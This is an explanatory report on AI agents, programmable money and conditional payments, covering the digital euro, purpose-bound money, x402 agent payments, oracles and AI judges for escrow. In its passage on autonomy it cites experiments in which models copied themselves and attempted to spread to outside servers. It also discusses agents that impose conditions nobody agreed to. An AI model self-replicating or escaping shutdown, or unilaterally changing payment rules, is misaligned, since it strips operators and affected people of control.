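# AI agents that enforce conditions on programmable money: irreversibility, human approval and oversight

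## How programmable payments work and where AI agents enter

A programmable payment system lets software make a transfer depend on stated conditions. Banks have long offered something similar but simpler, the standing order, which can pay rent automatically on the first of each month. Newer systems can hold a buyer's money until a parcel arrives, or let someone on benefits spend a sum only in certain shops. Since 2025, companies have been enabling AI agents to initiate payments. An AI agent here means a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction.

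Many programmable payments are hard to reverse, which makes them an awkward match for AI agents. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out that payment systems run on fixed and predictable rules, whereas a language model can give different responses to the same request. They worry more about agents making irreversible payments without proper controls than about agents reasoning about payments. Oversight involves deciding what those controls should be, who should exercise them, and at which point in a payment.

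### Ledgers, wallets and code that holds money

Every payment system keeps a ledger, a record of who holds how much. A bank's ledger is private, while a blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, agreeing on each new entry, so that in principle no single company controls it. People hold money on a blockchain at an address, which works roughly like an account number. They move the money with a private key, a secret number that software uses to sign instructions with a signature everyone else can verify. A wallet is the program or device that stores the key.

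The network carries out any valid instruction that has the right signature. The signature does not show whether a person, a short script or an AI agent made it, which is a large part of why agents appeared on these networks early. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that before a software agent can act as a counterparty in conventional finance, someone has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks and settle who is liable. A software-controlled address on a public ledger can skip these steps. Gong adds that this makes such ledgers convenient for experiments but does not make them safer.

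A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that holds or moves assets according to its code. Once someone sends it money, the code determines where that money may go. The program can't access information from outside the ledger by itself, so it depends on an oracle, a source that supplies facts such as the delivery of a parcel. It also can't start by itself, so someone has to send a message to make it run. That message, or the act of sending it, is called the trigger.

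The money in such a contract is often a stablecoin, a privately issued token whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed against a currency such as the dollar. A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that, like a banknote, is a direct claim on a central bank. Either can carry conditions. Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of lending, trading and similar services that smart contracts run. Much of the public record of what goes wrong when code controls large sums comes from DeFi.

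### Five steps and two examples

Enforcing a condition takes five steps. Someone writes a rule. Evidence arrives about whether the condition holds. Someone or something triggers the rule. The system then executes or blocks the payment. Finally, a person who thinks the outcome is wrong seeks a remedy.

For example, a buyer might order goods for 200 euros and agree with the seller that software will hold the money, pay the seller once the goods arrive, and refund the buyer if nothing has arrived by a set date. That agreement is the rule, and the courier's scan at the door is the evidence. The courier's system or the seller might send the trigger, or the buyer might tap a button marked "received". The software then pays the seller. If the box turns out to contain the wrong goods, the buyer has to go to the seller, the platform or a court, because the software has already released the money.

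The other example is an allowance of 200 euros a month that its holder can spend only on food. A public authority writes the rule, including the list of shops and goods that count. The evidence is the shop's registration and the contents of the basket, and the holder triggers the rule by trying to pay. The payment then goes through or the till refuses it. A holder whose shop is missing from the list can complain to the authority, but will probably have to leave without the food in the meantime. The purchase in the earlier example is called a conditional payment because the money is ordinary, while the allowance is called programmable money because its units carry limits on how the holder can spend them.

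The purchase and the allowance also differ in which mistake is more serious. In the purchase, it is usually a payment that should not have been released, which leaves someone visibly 200 euros short. In the allowance, it is a wrongful refusal. No one looks for that mistake because no money goes missing, and the person refused had no part in writing the rule.

India already runs something close to this allowance. In a pilot that began in Puducherry in February, beneficiaries receive food subsidies as tokens of the digital rupee, the country's CBDC, which they can use only for the grain they are entitled to, at authorised shops (News On AIR, 2026). In August the government extended the scheme to eligible beneficiaries in Chandigarh and in Dadra and Nagar Haveli, according to ThePrint. Beneficiaries trigger the payment by presenting a QR code or coupon code at the shop, according to Vikaspedia's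 *Central Bank Digital Currency in the Public Distribution System*. The scheme in these accounts is fixed automation based on a list of goods, a list of shops and the beneficiary's code.

Conditions can also reward holders. Suppose the authority adds a 10-euro rebate for anyone who spends at least 50 euros of the month's allowance on fruit and vegetables. The same five steps apply, with till records as the evidence and the trigger at the end of the month. The stakes are lower, since a holder who misses the target still has the 200 euros. But someone must still decide whether frozen chips count as a vegetable, and a holder whose till records went missing still needs somewhere to complain.

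### What an AI agent could take over

An agent could do the work at any of the five steps, though more easily at some than at others.

Language models are well suited to writing rules. Davidovic and Tourpe describe agents that turn a loosely stated wish, such as buying the latest book on some subject at the best price, into instructions that other software can process. This is mostly harmless for the 200-euro purchase, because both sides can read the terms before any money moves. It is riskier for the allowance. If a ministry decides that the money is for food, and an agent turns "food" into a list of forty thousand products, the agent has decided whether infant formula and hot meals count, quite possibly without any official ever looking at that part of the list.

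At the evidence step, an agent can do what older software could not. It could judge from the courier's photograph whether the right parcel is at the right door, or read an untidy receipt and separate the food from the other items. Its output would then serve as the oracle for the payment.

Agents have advanced furthest in triggering payments. An agent with a wallet can send the message that releases held money, or start a payment itself. Gong divides the history into three stages. In the first, smart contracts and trading bots followed rules. In the second, language models explained transactions or flagged faulty code, while people or scripts still took the actions. In the current stage, agents read the ledger, infer what the user wants, and sign transactions.

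Settlement, the actual movement of the money, has the least room for an agent, and Davidovic and Tourpe want to keep it that way. They propose three layers as a design principle, not as a description of all existing systems: agents work out what to pay, rule-bound software checks their authority, and a third layer executes the instruction without changing it. Agents are more likely to block other people's payments than to settle them. The Atlanta Fed's *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Payments* (2025) describes agents that keep a profile of each customer and feed a risk score, which can automatically trigger a block on access, a request for extra authentication or an escalated alert. Davidovic and Tourpe likewise expect compliance agents to flag suspicious transactions, escalate difficult cases and adjust controls.

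The three layers end at settlement. Remedies come afterwards, and agents are moving into that stage too. Davidovic and Tourpe cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 agents could resolve up to 80 percent of common customer-service issues on their own. That may be better than waiting for a call centre when a parcel is late, but it could also mean that one agent refuses an allowance holder's payment at the till and another, perhaps built on the same model, hears the complaint. A single agent could technically draft the terms, judge the photograph, release the money and answer the buyer afterwards, in which case the steps would remain formally separate but no longer act as checks on one another.

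### Automation, discretion and autonomy

Most conditions don't need an agent. A rule such as "If the courier's system reports delivery, pay the seller" is fixed automation. The same input always gives the same result, so anyone who reads the rule can predict it. An agent has discretion. If the courier's system reports delivery but the photograph shows a stranger's porch, the fixed rule still pays the seller, while an agent might pay, wait, or write to the buyer first. Discretion lets the agent catch cases that the rule's author didn't anticipate, but it also means nobody can predict exactly what the agent will do in the next such case.

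An agent's discretion matters for oversight only if the agent can also act. Gong uses this test to define agent-to-agent finance, which may include a simple script with authority over a wallet but excludes a clever customer-service bot that cannot create any obligation.

A wallet automates an AI agent's payments, so the agent can transact without a person approving each step. Companies that sell these wallets often describe this as autonomy, reasoning that software that can earn and spend can look after itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies meet, rejects that description and distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. *Intelligence autonomy* is the capacity to act on one's own perception and learning instead of a script, and current agents have a good deal of it. *Execution autonomy* is resistance to tampering, censorship and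 shutdown, which is what people usually mean when they call a smart contract autonomous. A wallet provides neither, because it does not make the model more intelligent and the operator can still switch off the servers on which the agent runs. Automating payments does not require a blockchain either, since software can also operate conventional payment systems.

The argument holds for an agent running on its operator's machines, which is the usual case. Allen and colleagues also take seriously the prospect of agents that nobody can shut down. They cite experiments in which models copied themselves on a single machine, and a 2025 test in which models managed many of the separate tasks involved in spreading to outside servers but could not complete the whole sequence. AI models have improved considerably since that test, so it offers little reassurance about current models.

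Switching off an agent stops future payments but does not reverse those already made. An agent without execution autonomy can also trigger a smart contract that has it, and the contract will keep running even if the operator halts the agent. An operator can therefore control the agent without controlling the money. Responsibility is separate from both kinds of control. In Gong's account, the legal principal, the party for whom the agent acts, remains a person or an institution however much of the work the software does.

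### How much agents pay today

The most widely circulated figure comes from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm. It counted payments made through x402, a protocol that builds the price and the payment into an ordinary web request, on Base, a blockchain incubated by the crypto exchange Coinbase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the running total, only about 1,500 in the middle of 2025, had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87 percent of the payments were for less than 10 cents. Typically, a developer puts stablecoins into an agent's wallet and the agent buys what its task requires, such as live web data, a code-checking tool or an answer from a stronger AI model, without anyone approving each purchase. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

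Payments this small had failed on the internet for decades. Allen and colleagues say this was mainly because people found it tiresome to judge whether each page was worth a few cents. Software can make these decisions without tiring, under a policy its owner sets once. Card fees are also a factor, since they can exceed the price of a ten-cent service.

The number of x402 payments makes the activity look larger than it is. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements across Base and two other blockchains since May 2025, an average of about 26 cents each. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower total of roughly $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, after adjustments. Transfers above one dollar made up about 95 percent of the value by early 2026, according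 to Chainalysis data in crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. The same article links an early jump in the transaction count to the launch of a speculative token.

It is also unclear how many of the payers were agents. A scheduled script and an AI agent leave identical records on the ledger, so Hodge had to infer the difference from behaviour. He first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total to $25.62 million. He then applied a loose test and a strict one. Under the loose test, payers counted as agents if their payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount, which put the agents' share at 7.5 percent. The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public register of agents or to have bought from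 more than one seller, which reduced the share to 0.6 percent. Agents therefore spent between about $150,000 and $1.9 million over the whole period. Hodge concedes that the method may miss agents that buy one service repeatedly at one price, and there could be many of those. Even so, the 138 million is best read as including a great deal of other software as well as agents.

Whatever the true share, these are mostly purchases. An agent spends its owner's money on something the owner's task needs, and if it chooses badly, the owner loses money, usually cents. When an agent withholds a seller's 200 euros or refuses a family's food payment, the loss falls on someone who did not choose the agent. There is little public evidence of agents doing this. Automated systems have long judged other people's payments. American Express used rule-based software to help authorise credit in the 1980s, and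 banks adopted neural networks for scoring fraud in the 1990s. But most of that software produced a score or applied a rule, and Davidovic and Tourpe describe the use of agents in payments as still early and limited. The Indian food tokens use fixed rules to restrict what people can buy, while the agents on x402 exercise discretion but do not restrict anyone.

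## Restricted money and conditional payments

Few people object to software holding a buyer's 200 euros until the parcel arrives. People worry much more about money that can be spent only in certain shops, and the lawmakers drafting rules for the digital euro, a proposed central bank digital currency (CBDC) for the euro area, intend to ban it. How much the ban would protect people depends on exactly what it covers and whether someone could impose the same restriction in another way.

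### Three arrangements

In a conditional payment, such as the 200-euro purchase, software moves ordinary money once an agreed condition is met. Units of programmable money carry their own limits, which can cover who spends them, where, when and on what. A third arrangement, purpose-bound money, is ordinary digital money wrapped in a voucher-like rule, which is removed once the holder spends the money as the rule requires. A grocer who accepts purpose-bound food money can then use it to pay the rent, while programmable food money might still buy only food.

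Three questions are usually enough to tell them apart.

| | Who sets the rule? | Did the payer agree to it? | Does the limit follow the money to its next holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional payment | The payer and the payee | Yes | No |
| Purpose-bound money | Whoever issues the voucher, such as a ministry or an employer | Only by accepting the voucher | No, it ends with the first proper purchase |
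| Programmable money | The issuer or operator of the money | Not necessarily | It can |

An allowance has two payers, which complicates the question of whether the payer agreed to the rule. The ministry pays the holder, and the holder pays the grocer. The ministry agreed to the rule by setting it. The holder accepted the rule by taking the money, but that is weak agreement when the alternative is going without food. "The payer" is therefore best read as the holder, whose spending the rule restricts.

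### Programs and restrictions are different things

*A Framework for Programmability in Digital Currency* (George, Dryja and Narula, 2023), a paper from the MIT Digital Currency Initiative, identifies three sources of confusion about programmable money. Many people assume that only a blockchain can run programs on money. Many also treat "programmable money" as another name for money with spending restrictions. Finally, designers have no shared terms for comparing their choices.

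The paper defines programmable money as having four parts: a format for storing value and data, a set of instructions for writing programs that move the value, an environment that runs the programs, and rules about who may create, call and check the programs. The environment also gives users some reason to believe the programs will execute as written, which the paper calls a coherence guarantee. On a blockchain, this guarantee comes from many computers running the same code, but a central operator backed by regulation could also provide one.

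This definition doesn't mention a limit on spending, and letting users write programs doesn't require one. A bank can also restrict what an account pays for without letting customers write programs. If a central bank built a list of approved shops into its ledger but gave users no way to write their own programs, its money would not be programmable in George and colleagues' sense, though it would match almost exactly what EU lawmakers mean by the term. The table above follows the narrower European usage.

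The framework's account of where a program can run is its most useful part for oversight, because the location largely determines who can change the rule. Users' own programs can run in a shared environment, as smart contracts do. Rules can also sit inside the operator's core system, where George and colleagues place expiry dates and lists of permitted recipients. They warn that such rules could give the operator too much fine-grained control, and say that any use of that control would have to be predictable and justifiable to keep the public's trust.

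A program can also run on the user's own device. In one example, Alice writes a script that logs in to her bank each month and pays Bob. The script acts only for Alice, so it cannot arbitrate between her and Bob. The last option is for an intermediary such as a bank to run programs for its customers, though it may also decide which programs they can have.

These locations can be combined, which complicates any ban on restricted money. If a currency supports sufficiently expressive smart contracts, its users can issue tokens on top of it with restrictions written into them. Even if a central bank put no limits on its own units, someone else could build restricted money out of them.

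### What the digital euro would permit

The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the digital euro included the sentence "The digital euro shall not be programmable money." The European Parliament's economic committee (2026) kept that sentence in the report it tabled in June. The committee's text defines programmable money as units "with an intrinsic logic that limits each unit's full fungibility". Money is fungible when its units are interchangeable. A recital in the explanatory preamble gives the examples of units that can buy only certain types of goods or services and units that expire after a set time.

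The article that contains the ban also requires the European Central Bank (ECB) to support conditional payments. The text defines these as payments instructed automatically when pre-defined conditions agreed by the payer and payee are met. They are available only online, although the digital euro would also work offline, with money passing directly between two devices. The recital's examples include standing orders, machines that pay for their own spare parts, and charging when electricity is cheap.

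The ECB would have to issue common standards for such payments and build certain functions into the settlement system, the central record of who holds which digital euros. The function that the text names is the reservation of funds. In the case of the 200-euro purchase, it would probably work like this:

1. The buyer and the seller agree that the money is due on delivery, and the buyer's payment provider asks the settlement system to reserve 200 euros.
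2. The system sets the money aside. The buyer can't spend it elsewhere, and the seller doesn't have it yet.
3. The buyer confirms delivery, the provider sends the instruction, and the system transfers the money.
4. If the deadline passes without a delivery, the provider releases the reservation and the buyer can use the money again.

The seller is assured that the money exists, and the buyer keeps it until the goods arrive. The settlement system needs no information about the parcel. According to the ECB (2025), payment providers would develop the layer that enables conditional payments, building on the reservation function and common standards. In the MIT framework's terms, the central bank would supply one small, general tool and the intermediaries would write the programs. An AI agent that judged deliveries would therefore most naturally belong to a bank or a payment company, outside the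 core system.

The committee's text addresses the possibility that a provider might rebuild restricted money from conditional payments. The recital adds that conditional payments should not have as their "object or effect" the use of the digital euro as programmable money. It is unclear how much this limits providers, because recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding by themselves.

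Suppose a ministry agrees with grocers that it will pay them whenever a benefit holder buys food. This fits the definition of a conditional payment, because the payer (the ministry) and the payee (the grocer) have both agreed to the condition and the grocer receives unrestricted money. The benefit holder never owns a digital euro, only an entitlement to have the ministry pay, and still cannot use it to buy shoes. The ban on programmable money is more naturally read as protecting the uniformity of the currency and leaving public authorities free to attach conditions to benefits, though a court might decide that this arrangement is programmable money in effect.

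### What has been tried, and when people might use it

The ECB set up an innovation platform in October 2024 and reported the results in September 2025. Almost 70 participants joined, including merchants, banks, start-ups and academics. The "pioneers" ran technical experiments, while the "visionaries" collected longer-term ideas. Participants used a simulated digital euro environment to try out online purchases in which the seller is paid after the buyer confirms delivery, automatic insurance reimbursements, quicker refunds for delayed services, and public transport fares that adjust to the best available price. They also examined payments between businesses, which involve larger sums and more complicated contracts.

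The ECB describes these tests as successful, and they are decent evidence that the components work together. They don't show how well the system would handle disputes, because the simulations involved no real deliveries and the ECB's announcement gives no figures for payments wrongly released or withheld. The online shopping example also relies on the buyer's own confirmation, so it doesn't test the harder problem of judging whether a condition has been met when the buyer and seller disagree.

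In September 2026 the ECB opened a new round of digital euro activities with its *Call for expressions of interest in a new wave of digital euro* (2026). Piero Cipollone, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, had outlined the year's work to Parliament's economic committee in March. In *The digital euro*, Cipollone (2026) explained that an experimentation strand would concentrate on conditional payments and on services such as electronic receipts, bill-splitting and budgeting tools. A separate exploration strand would cover features for later releases, including AI in payments and payments between machines.

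One idea he mentions is to replace fixed subscriptions with conditional payments. A customer would authorise the payment at the start of the month and be charged later according to actual use. This is convenient, but the customer would have to agree to a rule for calculating the price before knowing the price.

Cipollone is studying AI payments partly because he does not want Europe to depend on foreign companies for them, as it already does for many payments in shops. The work is at an early stage, and AI agents are not among the features planned for the first release.

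The EU has still not adopted the digital euro regulation. The headline of Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026) indicates that EU institutions were negotiating the text in November. Cipollone's timetable, under which the ECB might issue the digital euro from 2029, assumed that lawmakers would adopt the regulation during 2026.

The digital euro pilot will start in the second half of 2027 and is expected to run for 12 months. The ECB (2026) selected 36 payment service providers for it in July. According to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026), staff at the ECB and 19 national central banks will pay with a "beta" digital euro that lacks legal tender status, so people will not generally be obliged to accept it. The merchants will include canteens on central bank premises and some online shops.

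Cipollone describes a pilot of payments between people and from people to businesses, and mentions conditional payments only in connection with the innovation platform. Central bank staff buying lunch in the pilot can show whether the system is reliable and easy to use, but their purchases are unlikely to show how a restriction or a disputed condition affects someone short of money.

The committee's text also requires the ECB to announce the date of first issuance at least two years in advance. To issue in 2029, the ECB would have to announce the date by the end of 2027, before it has the final results of a 12-month pilot that starts in the second half of that year. The negotiators may change this requirement, and the ECB could postpone issuance.

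### Countries that restrict or steer spending

Singapore has developed the idea of purpose-bound money furthest. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, published a technical paper on it in June 2023. The design puts ordinary digital money inside a wrapper of code that carries the conditions. When the holder passes the wrapped money to a shop, the code checks the conditions and, if they are met, releases the money to the shop. The central bank and its partners applied the same design to online shopping, where the seller received the money once the customer had the goods. Singapore's term is broader than the one in the table because it also covers arrangements that the buyer and seller have both agreed to.

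China has used the e-CNY, its CBDC, for both restricted gifts and ordinary conditional payments. In October 2020, authorities in Shenzhen gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 yuan each, which they had to spend at participating shops within about a week. Chinese institutions have also used e-CNY smart contracts to hold customers' prepaid fees and release them as a business delivers its services. This protects customers who have paid for a year of lessons if the school closes partway through. The central bank's official position is closer to the European one than these uses might suggest. Its 2021 white paper on the e-CNY permits smart contracts that do not impair the currency's monetary functions.

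The Indian food tokens are the clearest example of restricted money. Whether they count as purpose-bound or programmable money depends on what the shopkeeper receives. If the tokens become ordinary digital rupees in the shopkeeper's account, the restriction has ended. The distinction makes no difference to the beneficiary.

Pilots like these can show that the money reached the intended shops. To find out whether the restriction did any good, researchers would also have to compare people who received restricted money with similar people who received the same amount in cash.

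### Four hard cases

A ministry restricts an allowance to food, and the holder has no say in the rule. The allowance can work in three ways, all of which are the same experience for the person at the till. If the grocer receives ordinary money, the allowance is purpose-bound. If the units stay food-only in the grocer's hands, it is programmable money. If the ministry keeps the money and pays the grocer directly, it can be a conditional payment.

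Expiry is one of the two examples of programmable money in the committee's recital, so digital euros that expired at the end of the month would clearly breach the ban. But a government could instead issue a stimulus voucher that expires, and pay shops in ordinary digital euros for the vouchers they accept. The shops' money would have no expiry date, though voucher holders would still lose anything they left unspent.

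The ECB plans to cap how many digital euros a person can hold, mainly to keep people from moving large sums out of banks. *The digitalisation of money, payments and finance* (Cipollone, 2026) lists the cap among the safeguards for banks, along with paying no interest on digital euros. The central bank sets the cap without asking individual users. But a holding limit does not make the digital euro programmable money, because the limit applies to the account and every unit that leaves the account is interchangeable with any other.

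According to the European Parliament's *Establishment of the digital euro* (2026), a summary of the committee report, businesses could keep incoming digital euros for at most 24 hours. This limit looks more like an expiry date, but businesses would lose no money because they would then move it to an ordinary bank account.

Even a limit this simple requires data. Because people may have accounts with several providers in different countries, the European Parliament text provides for a single access point that records user identifiers and the related limits. A rule about what people buy would require far more data.

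The ECB's innovation platform considered wallets designed to teach children to spend and save responsibly. A parent might block purchases of sweets or allow 10 euros a week. The child has not agreed to these limits, which may be stricter than any that a ministry would try to impose. But the limits don't change the currency itself, so the shop still receives ordinary euros.

The parent's limit shows most clearly that the European ban protects only the fungibility of money, meaning that the money is equally good for everyone who might receive it. Banks, employers, ministries and parents can still use accounts and entitlements to restrict spending while every euro remains fungible. The ban is worth having because it would stop the issuer from restricting everybody's money at once, but it is not a general guarantee that people can spend their money freely.

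### Should anyone restrict spending?

Supporters of restrictions can appeal to the wishes of whoever provides the money. A ministry that raises taxes to feed children has some claim to see the money spent on food, and voters who would refuse a cash payment may accept a food allowance. Restrictions can also reduce theft and diversion, because a grain token tied to a beneficiary's code is less useful than cash to a dishonest middleman or a relative who would otherwise take the money.

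The benefit is smaller than it appears, because people can rearrange their other spending. A household that already spends 300 euros a month on food can use a 200-euro food allowance to buy the same food, then spend 200 euros of its own cash on something else. For that household, the restriction has no effect beyond the cost of enforcing it. It affects only households that would have spent less than 200 euros on food, and some of these may have an urgent reason, such as a heating bill. An expiring stimulus voucher has a similar weakness, since people can spend the voucher and save their wages.

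Supporters can fairly reply that not everyone makes these adjustments, and that the poorest households have little other cash to move around. But the second point also means that the restriction most limits the people who are least able to cope with a mistaken refusal.

Opponents worry that restrictions on use would harm the currency as well as the people who hold it. George and colleagues argue that such restrictions would make a currency less fungible, less trustworthy and less stable, and would weaken the advantage it gets from being widely accepted. For example, someone who needs shoes might sell 200 food-only euros for 150 ordinary ones. If many such units circulated, shops would have to check what each payment could be used for before accepting it, and the euro would in effect become several currencies.

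Purpose-bound money largely resolves this objection, because the restricted units cease to exist when the holder first spends them at a shop. But it doesn't help the holder who needed shoes, for whom the allowance is still worth only 150 euros.

Surveillance is harder to avoid when money is restricted, because software that enforces a food-only rule has to check that the basket contains food. The digital euro, by contrast, is designed to limit surveillance. Under the European Parliament text, neither the ECB nor national central banks could link payments to an identifiable user, and no one would monitor individual offline payments. The electronic receipts explored through the ECB's platform would be encrypted so that only the buyer and the seller could read them.

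One possible way to hide the basket from the ministry is to check it at the till and send out only a yes or a no. This could be done with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The committee's text mentions them, but only as a general privacy measure. The method would work less well after a refusal, when the holder may have to show someone exactly what was in the basket to get the decision changed.

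The objection about control is that restrictions can expand over time. A government that builds a system for a food allowance can later remove fizzy drinks from the list of permitted purchases, limit which regions' shops count, and apply the list to pensions. Defenders answer that paper vouchers have long existed without leading to any of this, and that legislation can confine a scheme to its original purpose. The comparison with paper is only partly reassuring, because an operator can change a digital list for everyone overnight. Changing a paper scheme means printing new vouchers and informing every shop, which takes time and attracts attention.

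The arguments for restriction are therefore most persuasive for a gift or benefit with a narrow purpose, a published list of what it covers, and limits that end once the recipient pays a shop. They are weak for earned money, because no donor has a purpose to protect. They are doubtful, even with a good list, for a benefit that makes up most of a household's income, because the household has little other money to spend.

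### When an agent applies or changes the limit

Holders can at least read a fixed list of permitted purchases before they shop. If the list leaves out infant formula, a journalist or a charity can notice the omission and complain on behalf of all holders.

An agent could apply the rule "food only" directly, without a list of forty thousand products. This might be kinder to the holder, because a sensible agent would recognise infant formula as food even if no official had thought to list it. But the holder would no longer know what the money could buy until they reached the till.

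Using an agent would also make it harder to say what the system had guaranteed. George and colleagues' coherence guarantee gives users confidence that a program will execute as specified, and they suggest that a central operator could strengthen it by publishing proofs that programs ran correctly. If the program checks purchases against a fixed list, such a proof would settle most questions. If an agent makes the decision, the proof could establish that a particular model processed a particular basket and returned "no", but not that the model was right to decide, for example, that hot soup isn't food. An agent would also have difficulty meeting their standard for rules in the operator's core system, which is that any use of control should be predictable and justifiable. It can often produce a justification for a refusal afterwards, but it cannot easily make the refusal predictable.

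Changing a rule is more serious than applying it. The European definition of a conditional payment requires conditions that are pre-defined and agreed by both sides. Suppose the software in the 200-euro purchase is an agent, and it notices a rise in complaints about the seller. If it decides on its own to hold the money for another two weeks, it has imposed a condition that the seller never accepted. It seems reasonable for the parties to agree in advance that the agent can use its judgement within narrow limits, such as adding one delay of up to three days. If a clause let the agent add any condition it considered appropriate, the parties would technically have agreed, but they would know little about what they were accepting.

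Agents also make it easy to set a different limit for each person. A ministry with a fixed list applies one rule to everybody, but an agent could look at each holder's past purchases and tighten the rule for those it considered careless, or lower a spending cap during a week in which someone's behaviour seemed unusual. Each holder would see only their own refusals, so two neighbours with the same allowance might have different rules without knowing it. A charity that could have found a gap in a public list would have no single list to examine. People could then challenge a restriction effectively only if there were a record of the rule that applied to them at that moment.

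The ban on programmable money would do little about any of this, because the agent's limits would attach to accounts, entitlements or individual payments, as a parent's limit does, and all digital euros would remain interchangeable. Who the agent works for matters more. If Alice asks her own agent to stop her from spending more than 50 euros a week on takeaways, she can switch it off, and its unpredictability is mostly her own concern. She can't switch off an agent that her bank or a ministry runs.

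The ministry could keep some of the benefit of an agent's judgement by letting it approve items missing from the published list but not refuse any item on it. A person would have to authorise any new prohibition. People would sometimes persuade the agent to accept a bottle of wine as a cooking ingredient, so the ministry would need to cap such approvals to limit its losses. Losing the price of a bottle is still less serious than mistakenly refusing a purchase, which can leave a family without dinner.

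## Deciding whether a condition has been met

Software that makes a payment conditional needs information about whether the condition has been met. The condition determines where that information comes from and how much both parties must trust whoever supplies it.

### Ledger facts, outside facts and judgements

A smart contract can check some conditions by itself because they concern the ledger. It can read the date and the balance at an address, so it can apply a rule to refund the buyer if the money is still there on 30 June. Other conditions concern an event elsewhere that somebody has recorded, such as a courier's scan of a parcel. The rest need judgement, such as whether a translation is satisfactory or whether the shoes in the box match the picture. Someone has to compare what arrived with what the parties agreed.

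*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats these differences as matters of degree. It describes a task by its verifiability, meaning how hard and expensive it is to check the result, and by its subjectivity, meaning how much success depends on preference. A mathematical proof is easy to verify, so a client can safely give the work to a stranger. Open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision, and a client who wants a compelling logo usually has to comment on drafts.

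Cryptography lets a contract check more than dates and balances. In one example from *The Agent Economy* (2026), an agent hires another to run a computation, and the worker submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished. The contract verifies the proof and pays. The paper describes such a contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court combined. That description fits a computation with a definite answer, but this kind of proof cannot settle a matter of judgement, such as whether a logo is compelling.

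Many agent payments lack even this link between money and work. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that in x402-style purchases the service starts once the payment is confirmed. The ledger then proves that the agent paid, but any evidence of what it received is in separate logs.

Another way to avoid judgement is to write stricter terms. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which an agent works inside a sealed environment that holds the client's money, and a machine checks each clause of the contract. This works well for a budget limit, but deciding whether a hotel suits a family needs "a judgement that no formula gives". The parties could instead require two bedrooms, a pool and a high review score, but then the agent could book a hotel above a nightclub and still satisfy every clause.

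### Oracles

A contract can't look up the courier's scan because every computer that keeps the blockchain has to run the contract and reach the same result. If each one checked the courier's website, some might check before the scan and others after it. So an oracle looks up the fact once and posts it to the ledger, where every computer reads the same message. The contract can check who signed the message, but not whether the parcel arrived. A false message can therefore release funds, as happened in the theft from the DeFi project KelpDAO.

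One response is to let people challenge the oracle. UMA runs an "optimistic oracle and dispute arbitration system" in which anyone can assert a fact by posting a bond, a deposit that they risk losing. The system accepts the assertion if nobody objects during a set challenge period. Otherwise, holders of UMA's token vote on the answer. According to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, a review of one component built on this oracle, the requester registers the rules of the question and the permitted length of the challenge period before committing any money.

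Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses UMA to settle its markets. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports disputes in 558 of 140,582 Polymarket events, or about 0.4 percent. The disputed markets had about $972 million in trading volume. In one market, with over $200 million in volume, people bet on whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see the photographs, but people disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit. UMA's token holders finally decided "No", which angered many traders.

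The question seemed purely factual until a large sum depended on it. Contract writers would benefit from spotting such questions beforehand. Wen and colleagues gave four AI models the text of market rules and asked which markets would end in dispute. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but Wen and colleagues attribute most disputes to later events and conflicting reports, which no one could have foreseen from the rules.

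### An AI judge

Some conditions need judgement from the start. For these, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) proposes an AI judge, in the setting of markets where agents hire one another. Smart contracts would contain the payment terms and the limits on the task, such as a cap on computing power or a ban on using certain data. The AI judge would receive the finished work and these constraints, then return a verdict of pass or fail. The contract would act on the verdict, and a failure would stop the payment and bring in human or automated oversight.

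The judge would be a kind of oracle, but it would give an opinion rather than report an event, as a courier's scan does. The proposal is a short part of a conceptual framework, and no experiment supports it. Tomašev and colleagues add that the judges would need robust protection against manipulation, and that independent bodies should provide the judges and assess their performance strictly. Manipulation is a serious risk because the judge has to read material written by someone who wants to get paid.

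A pass-or-fail verdict also can't reflect partial success. If a translator does nine chapters well and botches the tenth, a person settling the dispute might award 180 of the 200 euros, but a contract that accepts only "pass" or "fail" pays either the full amount or nothing.

### ERC-8183, an escrow standard with an evaluator

Developers have proposed a similar arrangement as a standard for Ethereum, a widely used blockchain for smart contracts. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft from February, define an escrow, in which a contract holds a client's money while a provider does a job. A third party, the evaluator, decides who gets the money. A 200-euro translation would go like this:

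1. The client creates the job, describes it, sets an expiry date and names the evaluator.
2. The client and the provider agree on the price, and the client moves 200 euros in stablecoins into the contract. From then on, the client can't withdraw the money alone.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished translation, such as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
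4. The evaluator marks the job complete, and the contract pays the provider minus any fees. Or the evaluator rejects the job, and the contract refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

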